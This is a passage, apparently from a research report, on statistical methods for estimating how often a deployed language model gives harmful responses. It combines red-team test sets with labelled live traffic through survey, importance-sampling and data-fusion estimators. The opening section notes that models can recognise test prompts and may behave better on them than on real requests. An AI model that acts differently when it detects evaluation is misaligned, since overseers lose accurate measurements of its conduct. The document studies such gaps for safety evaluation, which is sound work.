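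Test prompts can also contain signs that they are tests, such as an exam-like format, and Williams and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 could identify nearly all conversations from traditional tests. If a model behaves better on such a prompt than on the same request from a real user, overlap fails, because the test set has no example of the request without those signs. If a developer puts both versions in the same topic group, the transfer assumption fails instead. Neither case contradicts the rule about identical inputs, because the two versions differ.

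### Zero harm in a test is compatible with any live rate

A model can pass a test perfectly and still be harmful in almost every live conversation. Kaur gives the argument in general form, and a hypothetical example illustrates it. Suppose a model always responds harmfully to one type of prompt and never to any other. This type makes up 1 in 100,000 of the prompts from which the testers draw, but 99% of live traffic. A test with 520 prompts has a 99.5% chance of finding no harm. The testers can then say with 95% confidence that the harm rate is below 0.57%, and they are right about the prompts they draw from, but the live harm rate is 99%. Changing the two shares can bring the live rate arbitrarily close to 100%.

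Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, turns this into a lower limit on the error of any estimate. Imagine two models that respond identically except to certain trigger prompts, where one is harmful and the other is not. Triggers make up a share ε of the test distribution and a share δ of live traffic, and L is the difference between the two models' harm rates on triggers. With m independent test prompts, the average error of any estimate of the live rate is at least

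(δL/4) · (1 − ε)^m

for at least one of the two models. The last factor is the probability that the test contains no triggers, in which case nobody could tell the models apart. If ε is 1 in 100,000, δ is 1%, L is 1 and the test has 520 prompts, the error is at least about 250 per 100,000, which dwarfs a harm rate of 7 per 100,000. A 95% chance of including even one trigger would take about 300,000 test prompts.

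This limit applies to testers who draw prompts from a fixed distribution. For testers who choose each prompt based on earlier answers, Srivastava proves a much smaller minimum error, proportional to ε instead of δ, unless cryptography protects the triggers. Skilled red-teamers may therefore have far less error than the formula suggests.

A milder form of this mismatch occurs in practice. GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 all had perfect scores on OpenAI's challenging prompts about extremism, but each had some flagged live responses. Williams and colleagues report live rates of 0.1, 2.0 and 0.8 per 100,000 for the first three models. Those rates are based on very few cases, but the test scores did not change at all.

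Both arguments assume that the testers have no data from live traffic. If a developer labels 3,000 randomly drawn live responses and finds no harm, the live rate is below about 0.1% with 95% confidence, whatever the red-team set contains. With labelled logs, prompts missing from the red-team set are not a problem as long as the developer recognises the gap and uses the logs for those prompts.

### How far public test sets are from ordinary traffic

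Kaur also measured how closely AdvBench and HarmBench, two widely used public sets of harmful requests, resemble 9,089 real user queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations. One measure was based on shared words and gave more weight to rare ones. The other used a small neural network to compare sentences by meaning. The average similarity among test prompts was 0.18 on the first measure and 0.19 on the second, while their average similarity to real queries was only 0.057 and 0.055.

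AdvBench and HarmBench also differed from each other about as much as they differed from the real queries. On two measures of the distance between whole collections, the test sets were 0.014 to 0.022 from each other and 0.014 to 0.020 from the real queries. Similar results on the two test sets would therefore be weak evidence that a model will behave the same way in live use.

A list of harmful requests naturally differs from a sample of ordinary questions. Kaur stresses that the measurement does not show how far the test sets are from real attack traffic, which they may resemble closely, and knows of no large public collection of real attacks that would allow a direct comparison. That comparison matters most for a combined estimate, since red-team results would mostly stand in for the small part of live traffic that looks like an attack. A developer can make the comparison privately, because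 its own logs contain whatever attacks users have tried.

Sheahan and Carroll's results suggest how much poor overlap can reduce accuracy. They ran OpenAI models on WildChat prompts, with the same safeguards as in the live product, and compared the results with live rates. Six of their categories are closely tied to tool use or long tasks, such as lying about tools or promising to work in the background. Errors for these categories were about 37 times as large as for the others. About two thirds of the WildChat conversations had no more than two user turns, so they offered few occasions for such behaviour. Poor overlap may not fully explain the larger errors, because tools are also hard to reproduce in a test.

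### Rewording and the limits of topic groups

A group may have to be very narrow, because even queries that ask for the same thing can differ greatly in how likely they are to produce a harmful response. Angell and colleagues had xAI's Grok-3 rewrite 309 harmful queries in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the model under test, and estimated the probability of a harmful response to each version. Rewrites often changed this probability by several orders of magnitude. For example, Microsoft's Phi-4 had about a 1 in a million chance of responding harmfully to a question about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, but a 19% chance when the question was reworded as "How can xenophobic beliefs be most potently spread?" This is an extreme case, since it was the most harmful of the 25 rewrites, and the study tested only small models that do not reason before answering.

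Even a group that contains only versions of one question can violate the transfer assumption. Suppose a red-team set includes 26 versions equally often. One produces harmful output 19% of the time, and the others almost never do. The group's test harm rate is about 0.7%. If only 1 in 1,000 live users who ask the question use the risky wording, the live rate is about 0.02%, almost 40 times lower.

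The form of a request also strongly affects how more recent models respond. *Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests* (2026) reworded requests for help with scientific misconduct as questions about whether the same action was acceptable, and the refusal rate across eight models rose from 52% to 88%. Grouping prompts by topic would put both versions together, even though a red-team set probably contains mostly requests for help and live traffic may contain many sincere questions about what is allowed.

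Changing a single word can also affect how a model responds. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) looked at harmless prompts that models wrongly refused. Replacing one word with a synonym that had no association with harm lowered the refusal rate by 3 to 28 percentage points, depending on the model, while replacing an unimportant word changed it by at most 2 points. Refusals of harmless prompts do not directly measure harmful output, but these results show that a model can treat two prompts with the same meaning differently.

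Sensitivity to wording is not a problem if both sources contain the same mix of wordings. Angell and colleagues randomly split their 7,725 rewrites into two parts and used one to predict the worst-case risk in the other, with good results. Random splitting makes the two parts similar, but no equivalent procedure makes a red-team set similar to live traffic.

Topic labels alone are thus a poor basis for grouping prompts. Yu and colleagues cite earlier work in which prompts with the single label "violent wrongdoing" fell into distinct clusters, such as planning an attack and role-playing in a story. They suggest grouping prompts by patterns in the model's outputs instead of by fixed categories. A developer could also group them by what the user asks the model to do, or by a classifier's risk score. Any of these methods should make the harm probabilities within a group more similar, but the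 rewording results suggest that large differences will remain.

### Checking the conditions

Red-team and live rates are comparable only if the same judge scores both sets of responses. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) applied several scoring methods to responses to one set of prompts. The set's own method rated 97% of the responses unsafe, while another rated about 12% unsafe. If one judge scored the red-team responses and another scored the live traffic, a gap this large could come entirely from the difference between judges.

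When the same judge labels both red-team and live responses, the most direct check is to compare their harm rates within each group. Ulichney and Coston note that the transfer assumption cannot be tested directly in their setting, where the target population has no observed outcomes. A developer with labelled live responses can test it, but harmful cases are scarce. In the imaginary model, 200,000 randomly drawn live responses include about 100 from the risky group, of which ten are harmful. The 95% interval for the group's live harm rate runs from about 5% to 18%, so red-team rates of 6% and 17% would both be consistent with it. A log of 1.3 million responses contains about 650 from this group, which would narrow the interval to roughly 8% to 12%. But labels for those responses would also give a fairly good estimate of the group's rate without any red-team data, so the developer would have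 less need for the check.

Qiu and colleagues provide a formal test of whether a combined estimate is converging on the true target value. They also prove that if the transfer assumption fails and the sources overlap only partly, the combined estimate can move arbitrarily far from the truth as the data grows.

Published figures allow a rough version of the comparison. Between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, the failure rate on OpenAI's challenging prompts about hate fell from 15.9% to 2.1%, while the live rate fell from 38.0 to 17.8 per 100,000. If all the live harm came from prompts like these and the transfer assumption held, such prompts would have made up 0.24% of live traffic under GPT-5.1 and 0.85% under GPT-5.2. Their share is unlikely to have more than tripled. More likely, the improvement on the test prompts carried over only partly to live ones, or much of the live harm came from other kinds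 of prompt.

Another check looks only at the prompts, so it does not depend on finding harmful responses. The developer trains a classifier to tell red-team prompts from live prompts in the same group. If it does no better than guessing, the two sources are alike in every respect that the classifier can detect. If it succeeds, its output shows where overlap is poor. With equal numbers of prompts from each source, and a classifier that gives prompt x a well-calibrated probability c(x) of being live,

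density ratio = c(x) / (1 − c(x))

A prompt with c(x) = 0.99 is thus 99 times as common in live traffic as in the red-team set. Live prompts with c(x) very close to 1 have practically no counterpart in the set, so the developer should estimate their harm rate from the logs. However, the classifier isn't trained to identify which differences affect harm, so it may rely on spelling mistakes that have no effect or miss a single word that has a large one.

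The same idea works for the test environment. Williams and colleagues took records of OpenAI employees' work with the coding product Codex and used a language model to simulate the tools. GPT-5.4 then saw a real and a simulated ending of the same task and had to pick the real one. It chose the simulated ending in 11.6% of cases at first, and in 49.5% once the simulating model could use the original tool results, the code and other records. Guessing would give about the same result as the second figure.

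Rerunning logged prompts in the test environment separates errors caused by the environment from errors caused by differences between prompts. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 respond again to prompts from its own live traffic and compared the harm rates with those of the original responses. Since the model and the prompts were the same, any difference beyond chance had to come from the environment. They then compared these reruns with GPT-5.4's responses to prompts from GPT-5.2's traffic, where only the prompts differed. The environment accounted for most of the largest errors. With a perfect copy of the live environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The team suspects the main cause was its software for generating responses, which differed from the live product's. It has since fixed that software.

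A developer can check whether the red-team setup matches the live system by running a random sample of logged prompts from a risky group through it. If the harm rate differs from the live one, something in the setup is wrong or missing. If the two rates agree but the red-team prompts in that group give a different rate, the red-team prompts are unrepresentative. The sample must be random because many prompts that produced harm once do so only occasionally, so rerunning only those prompts would give a lower harm rate the second time, even in a perfect copy of the live system.

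## Estimators that join the two sources

In the imaginary model from earlier, 0.05% of live traffic is risky and produces harmful output 10% of the time, while ordinary traffic produces it 5 times per 100,000 responses. Suppose the developer labels 200,000 randomly drawn live responses. The sample contains 100 risky responses, of which 14 happen to be harmful, and 199,900 ordinary responses, of which 10 are harmful. The developer also has labels for 1,000 red-team responses, all to risky prompts, of which 96 are harmful.

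The logs-only estimate is 24 harmful responses in 200,000, or 12 per 100,000, slightly above the true rate of about 10. Pooling the two sources gives 120 in 201,000, or about 60 per 100,000, which is far too high because risky prompts are about eleven times as common in the pool as in live traffic. Methods for correcting this come from survey sampling, computer simulation and semiparametric statistics, which estimates one quantity of interest while using flexible models for everything else. The methods differ mainly in what the developer must know or estimate about the red-team set.

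### Two overlapping sampling frames

A sampling frame is the list or map from which a survey draws its sample. Lohr (2025), in *Multiple frame methods for combining data sources*, traces the use of two frames to a 1962 paper by Hartley on agriculture. A frame based on areas of land covers every farm but is expensive to sample, while a list of farm operators is cheaper but incomplete. Hartley showed how to combine independent samples from the two. For a deployed model, live traffic is the complete frame, and the red-team set covers only the risky group within it. This group is the overlap, the survey term for the part that both frames cover.

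Hartley's estimator adds up the total outside the overlap, which only the complete frame can supply, and a weighted average of the two estimates of the total inside it. Red-team responses do not stand for any definite number of live ones, so a developer needs the version that multiplies rates by known group sizes:

θ̂ = (1 − W) · r̂_ord + W · [α · r̂_live + (1 − α) · r̂_red]

W is the share of live traffic in the overlap, r̂_ord is the harm rate among labelled live responses outside it, and r̂_live and r̂_red are the live and red-team rates inside it. The developer chooses α, the weight on the live rate. In the example, ordinary traffic contributes 5 per 100,000 whatever α is, and the rest depends on the choice:

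| α | Harm rate used for the risky group | Estimate per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (live labels only) | 14.0% | 12.0 |
| 1/2 | 11.8% | 10.9 |
| 1/11 (every label counts equally) | 10.0% | 10.0 |
| 0 (red-team labels only) | 9.6% | 9.8 |

Hartley chose α to minimise the variance. If the errors inside and outside the overlap are unrelated, the best α is

α = V_red / (V_live + V_red)

where V_live and V_red are the variances of the two estimates for the overlap. With equal true rates, the variances are inversely proportional to the numbers of labels, 100 and 1,000, which gives 1/11.

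The general formula subtracts a covariance from the numerator, and Lohr (2021), in *Multiple-frame surveys for a multiple-data-source world*, points out that α can then fall below 0 or rise above 1. If the developer samples users instead of single responses, and users who get harmful answers to risky prompts also tend to get them to ordinary ones, the errors inside and outside the overlap rise and fall together. If this correlation is strong enough, the best α is negative, so every additional harmful live response in the risky group lowers the estimate. The best α also differs between categories of harm, so separate estimates for each category may not add up to the estimate for all harm. A fixed α based on the number of labels avoids both problems but makes the estimate somewhat less precise.

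Lohr lists five assumptions under which the estimate is right on average. Applied to a language model, they are:

1. The two frames together make up the target population. Traffic missing from the logs, such as OpenAI's Temporary Chats, violates this unless the developer excludes it from the definition of the harm rate. Red-team prompts that no user would ever send lie outside the population, so the developer should drop them.
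2. The two samples are independent. OpenAI took its "challenging prompts" from production data, so a developer who does the same should check that no conversation influences both samples.
3. The developer knows, for every response in either sample, whether its prompt belongs to the overlap.
4. The live sample gives unbiased estimates both inside and outside the overlap. This requires a random sample, or weights that fully correct for selection, and a judge that makes no errors.
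5. The red-team set gives an unbiased estimate for the overlap. This includes the transfer assumption and, again, a judge that makes no errors.

The third assumption does not require the developer to match a live prompt with any particular red-team prompt. But mistakes in sorting can distort the estimate. Suppose a classifier puts 0.1% of live traffic in the risky group, and half of these prompts only look risky, such as a novelist's questions about a murder. The red-team set contains no such prompts. With α = 0, the developer multiplies the red-team rate of 9.6% by 0.1% instead of 0.05%, and the estimate rises from 9.8 to about 14.6 per 100,000.

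The fifth can fail even when the prompts are comparable, because testers and the judge of live traffic may define harm differently. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) describes practitioners who were unsure whether a response is harmful as soon as the model engages with a harmful query, or only if it gives accurate information that someone could act on. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) warns that inconsistent evaluation of harmfulness makes safety claims hard to compare. If the red-team labels follow the broader definition and the live labels the narrower one, every value of α except 1 (which ignores the red-team labels) mixes the two definitions. Lohr also shows that a small bias in the partial source can make the combined estimate worse than one from the complete source alone.

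Setting α to 0 has another drawback. A developer who labels no live responses from the risky group can't check whether the two sources agree on that group, and in the example would save only 100 labels. The 1997 National Survey of America's Families had the same problem. It drew one sample by telephone and another by area, because about 20% of American families in poverty had no telephone. Households in the area sample got the full interview only if they had no telephone. Only 1,488 of the 44,461 households interviewed were in this group, but including them raised the estimated share of children in households below twice the poverty line by about 3.6 percentage points. The design saved money, but Lohr notes that nobody could check whether the two samples would have given the same answers for households with telephones, since those households entered through only one of the samples.

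### Weighting each case in the pool

A developer can also pool all 201,000 labels and weight each response. Lohr describes a survey method from 1986, the single-frame estimator, that weights each case by the inverse of its combined chance of selection from all frames. *Optimally Combining Sampling Techniques for Monte Carlo Rendering* (Veach and Guibas, 1995) develops a similar idea for computer graphics, where programs estimate the brightness of each point in an image by averaging over randomly drawn paths of light. Different ways of drawing paths suit different parts of a scene, so it helps to combine several.

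Both are forms of importance sampling, which estimates an average over one distribution from draws out of another. As before, p(x) is the share of live traffic that prompt x makes up. Let t(x) be its share of the source from which the red-team prompts come, and λ the share of the labelled pool that comes from live traffic. The pool then behaves like a sample from the mixture

m(x) = λ · p(x) + (1 − λ) · t(x)

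and the estimate is

θ̂ = (1/n) · Σ y_i · p(x_i) / m(x_i)

where the sum runs over all n labelled responses and y_i is 1 for a harmful one and 0 for a harmless one. This choice of weights is the balance heuristic. A response's weight depends on its prompt and not on its source, so the same prompt gets the same weight whether a user or a tester sent it.

In the example, risky prompts make up 0.05% of live traffic and 0.547% of the pool, so each has a weight of 0.05/0.547, or 0.0914. Ordinary prompts each have a weight of 1.005. The weighted sum of the 110 harmful responses to risky prompts and the 10 to ordinary ones is 20.1. Dividing this by the 201,000 prompts in the pool gives an estimated rate of 10 harmful responses per 100,000 prompts.

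He and Owen (2014), in *Optimal mixture weights in multiple importance sampling*, cite a bound by Veach that limits how much better any other weighting of the same samples could be. For non-negative weights, the possible reduction in variance is at most

(1/n_min − 1/n) · θ²

where n_min is the size of the smaller sample. Here this is about 2% of the variance of the logs-only estimate. When harm is rare, θ² is so small that the developer has little reason to look for better non-negative weights, as long as the two distributions are known.

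### Why live traffic should stay in the mixture

Without labels on production outputs, each red-team result would be weighted by the density ratio p(x)/t(x), where p(x) is the density of prompt x in production and t(x) is its density in the red-team set. One harmful response to a prompt that is rare in the red-team set could then dominate the estimate.

Hesterberg (1995), in *Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions*, recommends including the target distribution itself as one component of the mixture. Since m(x) is never smaller than λ · p(x),

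p(x) / m(x) ≤ 1/λ

In the example λ is 0.995, so no weight exceeds 1.005. If people could label only 1,000 live responses and 9,000 red-team ones, λ would be 0.1 and the largest possible weight would be 10. Hesterberg generally uses values of λ between 0.1 and 0.5, and higher values when the other component is a poor guide to the cases that matter.

The limit on the weights also limits the variance. He and Owen give a bound that, for a yes-or-no outcome, becomes

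variance ≤ [θ(1 − θ) + (1 − λ) · θ²] / (λ · n)

The denominator λ · n is the number of labelled live responses, so the right-hand side is the variance of the logs-only estimate, apart from the tiny term in θ². Adding red-team responses with correct weights therefore cannot make the estimate noticeably less precise, no matter how badly the testers chose their prompts.

A developer should normally not rescale the weights to average exactly 1. Rescaling makes the estimate depend on the weights of harmless responses, which far outnumber harmful ones in live traffic. Hesterberg tested rescaling by estimating the probability of an event that occurs 1% of the time, with 40 simulated draws from a distribution centred near the event. Rescaling increased the mean squared error about 60-fold and made the estimate worse than one from simple random sampling. When 10% of the draws came from the target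 distribution, rescaling increased the error only about threefold.

### Estimating the density ratio

These guarantees assume that the developer knows both p(x) and t(x). That is true in simulations, where the author specifies the distributions, but not for a red-team set. Nobody can state the probability that a tester would write a particular prompt, or that an attacker model's prompt would survive several rounds of filtering. The developer therefore has to estimate the weights from the prompts themselves.

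The classifier described earlier, which tells live prompts from red-team prompts, can also do this. If c(x) is the probability that a prompt x from the labelled pool is live, then by Bayes' theorem

p(x) / m(x) = c(x) / λ

Qiu and colleagues use this weight in their estimator. The weight stays between 0 and 1/λ, whereas p(x)/t(x) grows without limit as c(x) approaches 1. In the example, 100 of the 1,100 risky prompts in the pool are live, so c(x) is 0.0909 and the weight is again 0.0914.

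The developer can also train the classifier on millions of unlabelled live prompts. The live share of the training data then differs from λ, so the developer first has to calculate the density ratio, with the earlier formula adjusted for the unequal numbers of prompts:

p(x) / t(x) = [c(x) / (1 − c(x))] · (number of red-team prompts / number of live prompts)

Substituting this ratio into the formula for m(x) gives the weight.

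For this purpose, the classifier must give accurate probabilities, which is harder than identifying the source correctly. If it puts c(x) at 18% instead of 9% for risky prompts, it still correctly treats them as mostly red-team prompts. But the error doubles their weight and raises the estimate from 10 to 15 per 100,000.

Choosing the features, meaning the properties of a prompt that the classifier can use, is also difficult. A classifier that recognises every red-team prompt by its exam-like format would give them all a weight of zero, leaving the logs-only estimate, which is safe but makes no use of the red-team set. A classifier that uses only the topic would give every wording the same weight, although Angell and colleagues found that rewording can change the probability of harm by orders of magnitude. If testers favour wordings that produce harm, the responses to those wordings then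 get too much weight. The features should therefore include all the properties that affect harm and no others, but the developer can only partly know which properties those are.

### A model of harm with a correction

Semiparametric data fusion uses these weights only to correct the errors of another model. *Efficient Estimation under Data Fusion* (Li and Luedtke, 2021) splits a target distribution into parts and allows different sources to inform each part. The harm rate depends on two parts: the mix of prompts and the probability of harm for each prompt. All logged traffic, labelled or not, can help estimate the mix of prompts, and both labelled sources can help estimate the probability of harm if that probability is the same in both.

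The calculation that Qiu and colleagues give for this case, extended to unlabelled traffic, works as follows:

1. Divide the data at random into several parts, or folds.
2. Set one fold aside. On the others, train a harm model q̂(x), which predicts the probability of a harmful response to prompt x from live and red-team labels together, and a classifier that supplies the weights ŵ(x).
3. In the fold set aside, average the harm model's predictions over live prompts, then add the weighted average of its errors on labelled responses.
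4. Repeat for each fold and average the results.

Leaving out the folds for simplicity, the estimate is

θ̂ = (1/N) · Σ q̂(x_j) + (1/n) · Σ ŵ(x_i) · [y_i − q̂(x_i)]

The first sum runs over N live prompts, most of them unlabelled, and the second runs over the n labelled responses in the pool. Statisticians call this a one-step estimator because it makes a single correction to an initial estimate. The folds keep a flexible model from being tested on the responses it was trained on.

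Suppose the harm model predicts a rate of 8% for risky prompts and 4 per 100,000 for ordinary ones, both too low. Its average prediction over live traffic is 8 per 100,000. It predicts 88 harmful responses instead of 110 among the 1,100 labelled risky ones, and 8 instead of 10 among the labelled ordinary ones. With correct weights, correcting for these errors adds 2 per 100,000, which brings the estimate back to 10 per 100,000. The next table shows what happens if the classifier also makes the earlier mistake of doubling the weight on risky prompts.

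| Harm model | Estimate with correct weights | Estimate with doubled weight on risky prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None (weighting only) | 10 | 15 |
| Correct | 10 | 10 |
| Too low, as above | 10 | 11 |

This property is called double robustness. With enough data, the estimate approaches the true rate if either the harm model or the weights are correct. When both are wrong, their errors multiply. In the last row, the harm model is 2 percentage points too low for the risky 0.05% of traffic and the weight is 100% too high, so the estimate is off by 1 per 100,000.

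Double robustness is especially useful for ordinary traffic. The harm model is trained on only ten harmful responses from that group, so it will probably be poor. But the red-team set contains no ordinary prompts, so a reasonable classifier will give every ordinary prompt a weight very close to 1/λ. The correction then removes nearly all the harm model's bias. In the risky group, the weights are harder to estimate, but the harm model is trained on 110 harmful responses.

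A reliable confidence interval requires more than one correct model. In general, the product of the two models' errors must shrink faster than 1/√n as the sample size n grows. Qiu and colleagues show that it is enough for each error to shrink faster than n to the power −1/4, in which case the estimator also reaches the efficiency bound. These results are for large samples, so a developer with a few dozen harmful live responses cannot be sure that they apply.

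### What double robustness leaves exposed

The estimate can be wrong even when both models are correct, because double robustness does not protect against a failure of the transfer assumption. Suppose risky live prompts produce harm 10% of the time and red-team prompts 20%, and the features do not distinguish them. Of the pool's 1,100 responses to risky prompts, about 210 will be harmful. A harm model that fits the pool perfectly therefore predicts 19%, its errors average zero, and the correction adds nothing. The estimate is about 14.5 per 100,000 instead of 10.

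Qiu and colleagues prove that the gain in precision requires this dependence on assumptions and models. Without further assumptions, an estimator that keeps its usual large-sample behaviour when both the harm model and the weights are wrong cannot reach the efficiency bound, and in large samples it can be no more precise than the logs-only estimate. The theorem does not cover unlabelled traffic. With that traffic, a developer can train the harm model on red-team data but take the correction from randomly drawn live labels alone, as in prediction-powered inference. The estimate is then valid even if the transfer assumption fails, but the correction is noisy because so few live responses are harmful.

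Li and Luedtke's overlap condition requires each source that informs the probability of harm to cover every kind of prompt in the target population, and no red-team set does this for live traffic. Qiu and colleagues relax the condition so that only the pooled data must cover live traffic, which they do once they include a random sample of labeled live traffic. Under either version, red-team prompts that no user sends cause no problems as long as the transfer assumption holds, because their correct weights are zero.

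Li and Luedtke applied their method to two trials of the same HIV vaccine, with data on 979 participants in one and 93 in the other. They assumed that people with the same age, sex, body mass index and a few other characteristics would have the same distribution of immune responses in both trials. A test found no strong evidence against this assumption, but with only 93 people in one trial, it could detect only fairly large differences. Combining the trials reduced the standard errors. They advise using outside knowledge, rather than such a test, to decide which sources to combine, because choosing sources with the same data used for the estimate makes the confidence intervals harder to justify. For an AI developer, outside knowledge would include how the testers wrote their prompts and whether the test setup matched the live product.

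Graham, Carone and Rotnitzky (2024), in *Towards a Unified Theory for Semiparametric Data Fusion with Individual-Level Data*, extend the theory to sources that agree on other parts of the distribution. One of their examples is a disease survey that uses a cheap, error-prone test, together with an outside study that has both the test result and the true diagnosis. With the judge as the test and human labels as the diagnosis, the harm rate is the average over live traffic of

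[v − f(x)] / [t₁(x) − f(x)]

where v is 1 if the judge flags the response and 0 if not, t₁(x) is the share of harmful responses to prompts of type x that the judge catches, and f(x) is the share of harmless ones that it wrongly flags. This is the Rogan-Gladen correction with separate error rates for each type of prompt.

Human-labeled red-team responses could supply these error rates if the judge is equally accurate on live responses to the same type of prompt, a more plausible assumption than equal accuracy on all prompts. But the method also requires the outside study to cover the same types of prompt as live traffic. A red-team set has almost no ordinary prompts, the source of most false alarms, so it cannot replace human checks of ordinary live responses. Graham and colleagues stress that analysts must justify each assumed match between sources case by case.

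### When the three methods give the same answer

All three methods gave 10 per 100,000 in the example. This is no coincidence, because with discrete prompt groups they can all reduce to

θ̂ = Σ Ŵ_g · (h_g + k_g) / (n_g + s_g)

Here Ŵ_g is the estimated share of live traffic in group g, h_g is the number of harmful responses among the n_g labelled live responses, and k_g is the number among the s_g red-team responses. The developer pools the labels within each group, computes one harm rate per group and averages these rates, weighting each by the group's estimated live share.

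Hartley's estimator takes this form if each group has its own α, equal to n_g / (n_g + s_g). In a group without red-team prompts, α is 1, so the live labels alone determine the rate. The balance heuristic takes the same form if the developer uses the pool's actual share of prompts in group g, (n_g + s_g)/n, for the mixture density. The one-step estimator does so if the harm model predicts exactly the pooled rate in each group. The model's errors then add up to zero within every group, and because all responses in a group have the same weight, the correction does too.

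Several conditions must all hold. Each prompt belongs to exactly one group, and neither the classifier nor the harm model uses any other information about it. All three methods use the same live shares, and every group with live traffic contains at least one labelled response. Labels within a group have equal weight, so a developer who oversampled suspicious live responses would first have to correct for that. The harm model must also be trained on the same responses that the correction uses, without splitting them into folds or smoothing its predictions across groups.

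Relaxing these conditions often changes the estimates little. Suppose the risky group makes up 0.05% of the labelled sample but 0.06% of a much larger unlabelled log of live traffic. Multiplying the log's share by the pooled rate of 10% gives a contribution of 6.0 per 100,000. The balance heuristic with the theoretical mixture density gives 5.9, because it divides by the expected number of risky prompts in the pool rather than the actual number. Larger differences can arise when the models use detailed features of each prompt, since a classifier and a harm model may generalise differently. But methods that use the same groups and pooled rates also have the same bias when red-team prompts in a group produce harm more often than live ones, so their agreement is not evidence that the transfer assumption holds.

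## How much the variance shrinks

The estimators above are right on average when the transfer assumption holds. The calculations below show how much precision the red-team cases add, assuming that transfer holds, that the judge makes no errors, and that responses are independent. Under these assumptions, a few thousand red-team cases can remove most of the variance of a logs-only estimate. But a developer with a large log can usually get the same precision from live traffic without assuming anything about the testers' prompts.

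### The variance formula

Take the estimate that pools labels within each prompt group:

θ̂ = Σ Ŵ_g · r̂_g

Here Ŵ_g is the estimated share of live traffic in group g, and r̂_g is the harm rate among all labelled responses in that group. Of those responses, n_g come from live traffic and m_g from the red-team set. The developer estimates the shares by sorting N random live prompts into groups, without labelling the responses to most of them for harm.

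Suppose first that the shares are known exactly. One label in group g is a yes-or-no outcome with variance r_g(1 − r_g), and the average of n_g + m_g independent labels has that variance divided by n_g + m_g. The transfer assumption justifies counting a red-team label as much as a live one. Multiplying the group's estimated rate by W_g multiplies its variance by W_g², and because the groups' errors are independent, their variances add.

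Suppose instead that the group rates are known and only the shares are uncertain. The estimate is then the average, over the N sorted prompts, of the harm rate of each prompt's group. A random prompt belongs to group g, with harm rate r_g, with probability W_g, so these rates have mean θ and variance Σ W_g(r_g − θ)². The variance of the estimate is that variance divided by N.

Adding the two parts gives

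variance = Σ W_g² · r_g(1 − r_g) / (n_g + m_g) + Σ W_g · (r_g − θ)² / N

The first sum is the error from labelling too few responses in each group, and red-team cases reduce it. The second is the error from not knowing how common each group is, and red-team cases don't affect it because it doesn't contain m_g. The formula leaves out some small effects, such as chance variation in how many labelled live responses fall into each group, which adds roughly 1% to the term for a group with about 100 labels.

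The formula passes a simple check. If there are no red-team cases and the developer sorts only the n randomly drawn responses that also get labels, the two sums add up to θ(1 − θ)/n, the variance of an ordinary random sample.

Both parts are standard in statistics. *Classifier Risk Estimation under Limited Labeling Resources* (2016) derives the first part for a classifier's accuracy, without the red-team cases. The second part comes from two-phase sampling, which collects easily obtained information on a large first sample and takes more laborious measurements on a smaller second one. *CPU Simulation Using Two-Phase Stratified Sampling* (2026) uses this design to measure processor performance, and notes that the first sample adds negligible variance when it is much larger than the second. According to *PPI is the Difference Estimator* (2026), the standard variance formula for prediction-powered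 inference omits the uncertainty that arises because the unlabelled pool is itself a sample. If a developer sorts every prompt from the period, the shares are exact and the second sum is zero.

### A worked example

The following example is hypothetical. Its figures come from the formula and not from any real system. Live traffic has three groups:

- ordinary prompts, with 98.9% of traffic and a harm rate of 1 in 100,000
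- sensitive prompts, with 1% of traffic and a harm rate of 1 in 1,000
- high-risk prompts, with 0.1% of traffic and a harm rate of 1 in 20

The overall harm rate is 6.99 per 100,000. The developer sorts 10 million live prompts and labels 100,000 responses drawn uniformly at random. About seven of those responses will be harmful, five from the high-risk group and one from each of the others.

The logs-only estimate is the number of harmful responses divided by 100,000. Its variance is about 7.0 in squared units of 1 per 100,000 (7.0 × 10⁻¹⁰), which corresponds to a standard error of 2.6 per 100,000. The variances below use the same squared units.

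Next, the developer adds 2,000 red-team cases to the sensitive group and 2,000 to the high-risk group.

| Source of variance | Live labels | Variance from live labels only | Variance with red-team cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompts | 98,900 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Sensitive prompts | 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| High-risk prompts | 100 | 4.75 | 0.23 |
| Uncertain shares | – | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| Total | 100,000 | 6.74 | 1.55 |

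The total variance without red-team cases is 6.74 instead of 7.0 because the 10 million sorted prompts give precise estimates of the shares. Adding red-team cases lowers it to 1.55, 78% below the logs-only variance, and reduces the standard error from 2.6 to 1.2 per 100,000.

Most of the reduction comes from the high-risk group. This group produces more than two thirds of the harm, but only 100 of the 100,000 live labels fall into it. The red-team cases raise that number to 2,100.

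A uniform sample would need about 450,000 labels to match this precision, so the 4,000 red-team cases improve precision as much as 350,000 more random live cases would. The gain is still smaller than the number of harmful responses suggests. The combined data contain about 109 harmful responses, which would give a relative standard error just under 10% in a uniform sample. Here it is 18%, the same as for a uniform sample with about 31 harmful responses. The error is larger because 100 of the 109 come from high-risk red-team prompts, which provide no information about the other groups.

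### The ceiling on the gain

Adding red-team cases reduces the variance, but with diminishing returns. With 200 cases in each of the two riskier groups, the variance is 51% lower than with logs alone. With 2,000 in each, it is 78% lower, and with 20,000 in each, it is 85% lower. Even an unlimited number would reduce it by only 86%, because ordinary prompts still contribute 0.99 to the variance and the red-team set contains none of them.

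In a uniform sample, n_g is W_g times the total number of labels n. For rare harm, a group's term in the formula is therefore roughly W_g · r_g / n, so each group contributes to the variance in proportion to the harm it produces. If the shares W_g are well known, the limit on the reduction is the fraction of all harm that occurs in groups the red-team set covers, which in this example is 6.0 out of 6.99 per 100,000. In the earlier two-group model, where ordinary traffic produced half of the harm, the limit would be about 50%.

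In the three-group example, a developer who wants a standard error of 0.5 per 100,000 therefore has to label nearly 400,000 ordinary responses, no matter how many red-team cases are available.

Qiu and colleagues give a general formula for the gain when the developer has no live prompts beyond the labelled ones. Applied to prompt groups, it becomes

relative reduction in variance = Σ v_g · m_g / (n_g + m_g)

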